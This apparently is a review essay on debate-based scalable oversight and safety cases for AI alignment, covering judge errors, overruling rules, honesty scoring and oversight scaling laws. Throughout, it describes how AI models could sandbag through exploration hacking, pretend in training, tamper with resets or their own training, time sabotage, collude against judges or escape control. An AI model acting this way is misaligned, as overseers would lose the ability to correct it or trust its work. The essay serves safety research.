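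Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". They published it to show which evidence is missing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment more broadly. Engineers in industries such as aviation use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while AI researchers have tended to write one to justify a finished system. The debate sketch avoids part of this criticism because it specifies the training method and working conditions before anyone has built the agent.

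### Good human input

A judge's random mistakes average out over many training examples. Systematic mistakes don't, because a model can learn to cause them.

Suppose a model can't solve some type of problem and the judge accepts 5% of its wrong answers. A certain phrase, which the model uses in 1% of its attempts, raises the acceptance rate to 60%. The table shows what happens if the model imitates its accepted attempts after each round of training.

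| Training rounds | Attempts that use the phrase | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 6% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 59% | 38% |
| 3 | 95% | 57% |

In a trial before training, the judge would have seemed fairly reliable. Nobody has to intend the deception, since training reinforces whatever worked. An opponent can warn the judge about the phrase, but that won't help if the judge finds the phrase more convincing than the warning.

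To support this premise, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. But a judge who does well on mathematics may still do badly on research plans, and nobody knows how low the rate of systematic error has to be. Since a model would stand in for the human judges in most debates, developers would also need evidence that it imitates them accurately. A capable judge model might misrepresent people's views on purpose, perhaps to help the model in training. Tests could show that the judge model lacks the ability to scheme, but this will get harder to show as judge models improve.

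Buhl and colleagues expect emotional and moral bias to be less of a problem in AI research than elsewhere. That may be optimistic, since a researcher who judges a new safety method will often want it to work. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without attempting sabotage, because alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear criteria and that people judge poorly. Three of the four people who wrote the debate safety case also worked on this paper. In the online version, they add that debate may not help much with such tasks, because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another. UK AISI, the government institute where much of this work began, is inviting research on people who must judge tasks they are bad at judging,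 such as those who can't tell from reading code what it will do.

### Letting the critic overrule the judge

In the post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving proposes a rule for debates in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own on a set of questions he picks. The set can contain at most a small share, ε, of all questions, where ε stands for how often people are wrong. Alice has to win despite these replacements.

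Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. Alice has 15 pieces of evidence, each of which depends on the answer to a different question, and she needs a majority of them. Bob overrules ten, leaving her with five, and she loses even though all 15 were sound. With 25 pieces, she would still have 15 left, two more than she needs. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of answers Bob could overrule. If people are wrong on no more than 1% of questions, their errors alone can't win the debate for her.

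In practice, Bob couldn't list his set because there are far too many possible questions. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking the copy, one question at a time, whether to overrule the judge. The debate software would also test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't overrule too often. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this. He also hasn't shown what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

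A bigger difficulty is deciding which questions to use when measuring the human error rate, ε. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer every debate toward strange questions within that 1%. Developers could instead measure ε on the questions trained debaters ask, which they can observe, but they would then have to assume that people are usually right about those questions.

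In the comments, one reader asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the true answers. A reply suggested having teams of experts spend more time on a sample of the questions or, failing that, raising ε until the method stops being useful and then lowering it slightly. The second suggestion bases ε on what keeps the method useful, which may not be safe. The reader also noted that the questions relevant to one debate may be a tiny share of all questions. Bob could then overrule every one of them, and Alice would lose however good her evidence was.

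Another approach is to make the judge harder to exploit. Carro and colleagues cite work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) on this, and plan to study complementary changes to the debate. Both approaches still require finding out where judges go wrong.

### Arguments the debaters can settle

Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments, and they ask for a proof that the protocol gives nearly the same answers as the full procedure. Such proofs now exist, but only for stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to show that arguments about AI research are stable, and left that part of the evidence blank. They think unstable questions limit the protocol's usefulness more than its safety, since it should return no answer to them.

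Even the full procedure could fail, because some true claims may have no step-by-step argument to support them. An experienced researcher may be right that an experiment isn't worth running but unable to say why, and a debate would then favour whoever has the clearer argument.

A debater can also change the meaning of a word between branches. To defend the password code, it might argue in one branch that the code is secure because it passes every test, and in another that secure code can't let an intruder in. Each argument sounds reasonable under its own definition of "secure". The judge sees only one branch, so it misses the switch. An opponent who could cross-examine the debater about both branches would catch it, but prover-estimator debate has no rule allowing this. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol can combine cross-examination with prover-estimator debate.

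### A model that holds back in training

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. Suppose a critic knows about a type of security flaw but never mentions it. It never earns a reward for pointing the flaw out, so training never teaches it to do so, a problem researchers call exploration hacking. If the proposer is a copy of the same model, it may not mention the flaw either, and the judge will then never hear of it.

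A developer can observe when training stops improving the reward. But the curve looks the same whether the debaters have run out of better strategies or are avoiding them. Buhl and colleagues therefore want what they call an exploration guarantee, evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. They suggest several ways to look for it:

- Draw many answers from a trusted model and see how much the best of them would have earned.
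- Train another model to predict how much further exploration would gain.
- Keep training Bob while leaving Alice unchanged, and see whether her reward drops.
- Examine the model's internal workings for signs that it is avoiding certain strategies.

None of these is ready to use, and Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a guarantee "a major gap". One clear weakness of continuing to train Bob is that Bob might be holding back too. Exploration also makes a bad judge more dangerous, because a model that explores more will find more of the judge's blind spots, so developers can't wait until they have solved this problem to improve the judge.

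### Training that continues after release

A model that behaves well in training may behave differently once people rely on it, because its tasks have changed or because it was only pretending. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep running debates about the model's actions while it works, for example about whether an action is the right next step, and to retrain it regularly on the verdicts.

They give a formula for how much harm could still occur. Let L be the most damage one decision can do, k the number of decisions between training updates, and ε the share of wrong decisions that remains after debate training. After T decisions, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system is at most of the order of

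L × k × √T + L × ε × T.

Dividing by T gives the average loss per decision, Lk/√T + Lε. The first term shrinks over time as the agent adapts to its new tasks. The second term never shrinks, because more training against the same judge can't remove errors the judge doesn't detect.

Evidence for this premise would mostly be about the training system, such as evidence that updates happen often enough and reach every copy of the agent. One objection is that the agent might interfere with its own training. Another is that further training could make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to cause harm.

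### A setting that can tolerate errors

Since nobody can tell which errors the judge will miss, Buhl and colleagues assume that each missed error is as harmful as it could be. They then try to show that sabotaging a project would take more bad actions than the agent could carry out without being caught. Experts would provide the evidence by working out how an attack might proceed and how many steps it would need.

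An average error rate can be misleading. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions in one run. If the errors were independent, 50 in one run would be practically impossible. But an agent that chose when to make errors could behave perfectly in four runs and make all 50 in the fifth, and its average would still be 1%. Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent such planning. Buhl and colleagues concede that the agent might tamper with the reset, or that separate copies might make the same choice without communicating because they reason alike.

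An added check requires the finished paper to survive several debates in a row. If each debate has an independent 30% chance of missing a false result, all five debates in a series would miss it about once in 400 times. But if the paper exploits a blind spot in the judge, all five may miss it for the same reason. A paper could also mislead without containing a false statement, and a debate about its truth might not reveal that.

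If one mistake could be disastrous, the safety case fails, because retraining would come too late to prevent the harm. Buhl and colleagues suggest running debates on many possible actions before the agent takes one, but they don't think this would be enough by itself. The password code is closer to this setting than to the sealed datacentre, because an attacker needs only one flaw.

### Scoring a protocol by whether honesty pays

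Even without a full safety case, a developer can test whether a protocol rewards honesty. High judge accuracy doesn't show that it does, because a judge who believes everything the model says will be accurate if the model is usually right. Such a judge would score more than 90% on the school mathematics problems given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025).

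They propose measuring the agent score difference instead. The experimenter has a model argue once for the true answer and once for a false one, and records how strongly the judge believes it each time. If p is the judge's probability for the true answer when the model argues for it, and q is the judge's probability for the false answer when the model argues for that, the score is

log p − log q.

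If p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, the score is about 0.29, so honesty has a slight advantage. A judge who believes everything gives probabilities of 1 and 1, so the score is zero. A negative score means that lying has the advantage. In a debate where identical debaters speak simultaneously, the measure is equivalent to a form of judge accuracy, but in consultancy the two can differ widely.

In a small test with 100 mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as judge, debate scored higher than the other methods. Consultancy did worse than a judge who heard no arguments, apparently because questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. Using four turns instead of two did not significantly change debate's score, though Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that the problems may have been too simple to need more turns.

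This measure suits training, which depends on which behaviour scores higher. For checking a single answer, the false positive rate is still more useful. An average can also hide exceptions. If honesty scores 0.3 higher than lying on 90 questions and lying scores 0.5 higher on the other ten, honesty still leads by 0.22 on average, but a model that can recognise those ten questions will learn to lie on them. The test also relies on models that lie when told to, and a model that has learned to deceive may be better at lying.

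### Oversight across a wider gap

Each of these tests uses a particular judge with particular debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the overseer becomes weaker relative to the model it oversees. They had models of varying ability play four games, and measured that ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Under the Elo formula, a 400-point lead means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in 11.

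Engels and colleagues also allowed a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every link has to succeed, so a chain of five links that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds only 59% of the time. The table shows the estimated success rates with the best number of links.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
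| Debate | Pick the right answer after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden traitor in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge in debate is barely more accurate than guessing, which is right 50% of the time. Debate's large lead over the other games is misleading because random play almost never wins those games. Success generally falls as the gap grows, and in debate it levels off at around 50%.

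The 51.7% figure for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation, because the weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart. The debates used just 20 questions from each of four sets. On the main set, about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates, which Engels and colleagues consider promising. They also assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, but advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

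### Older models and shorter tasks

The strongest public models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, are newer than any debater in the published tests described so far. Engels and colleagues tested models up to GPT-4o, and Elasky and colleagues tested models up to Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The tasks tested fall even further short of what is needed. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination gives students three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes per problem. Buhl and colleagues consider research tasks that would take a person five to 15 working days, roughly 200 to 600 times as long as one of those problems.

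As with the hidden-text studies, the measured accuracy rates are a poor guide to current models. Critics may still learn to alarm the judge as models improve, because the rules reward them for it, and more capable critics may do it more subtly. Newer models are also better judges, so debate's reliability depends on whether judges improve as fast as debaters. Carro and colleagues consider the gap between debater and judge narrow for the leading commercial models they tested. They assigned debaters fixed statements to defend, so their results describe typical claims, not the worst claims a debater could choose.

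Some of the good results with human judges may not last either. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They found that the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on whether it can be done

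At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Irving, now chief scientist of the alignment organisation Resolution, discussed scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying he expects that neither current human institutions nor any that closely resemble them could align a superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

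Yudkowsky's doubt about institutions would matter even if every theorem about debate held, because people still have to choose the judges, look for their blind spots and stop training when a test fails, possibly while competitors keep training.

Despite his disagreement, Irving doesn't think the problem is solved. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that AI companies' current plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" when models surpass human ability. Until then, people can usually recognise good work and correct mistakes, but afterwards models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. If he is right, trials of human judges need to happen before then, while people can still tell when a verdict is wrong.
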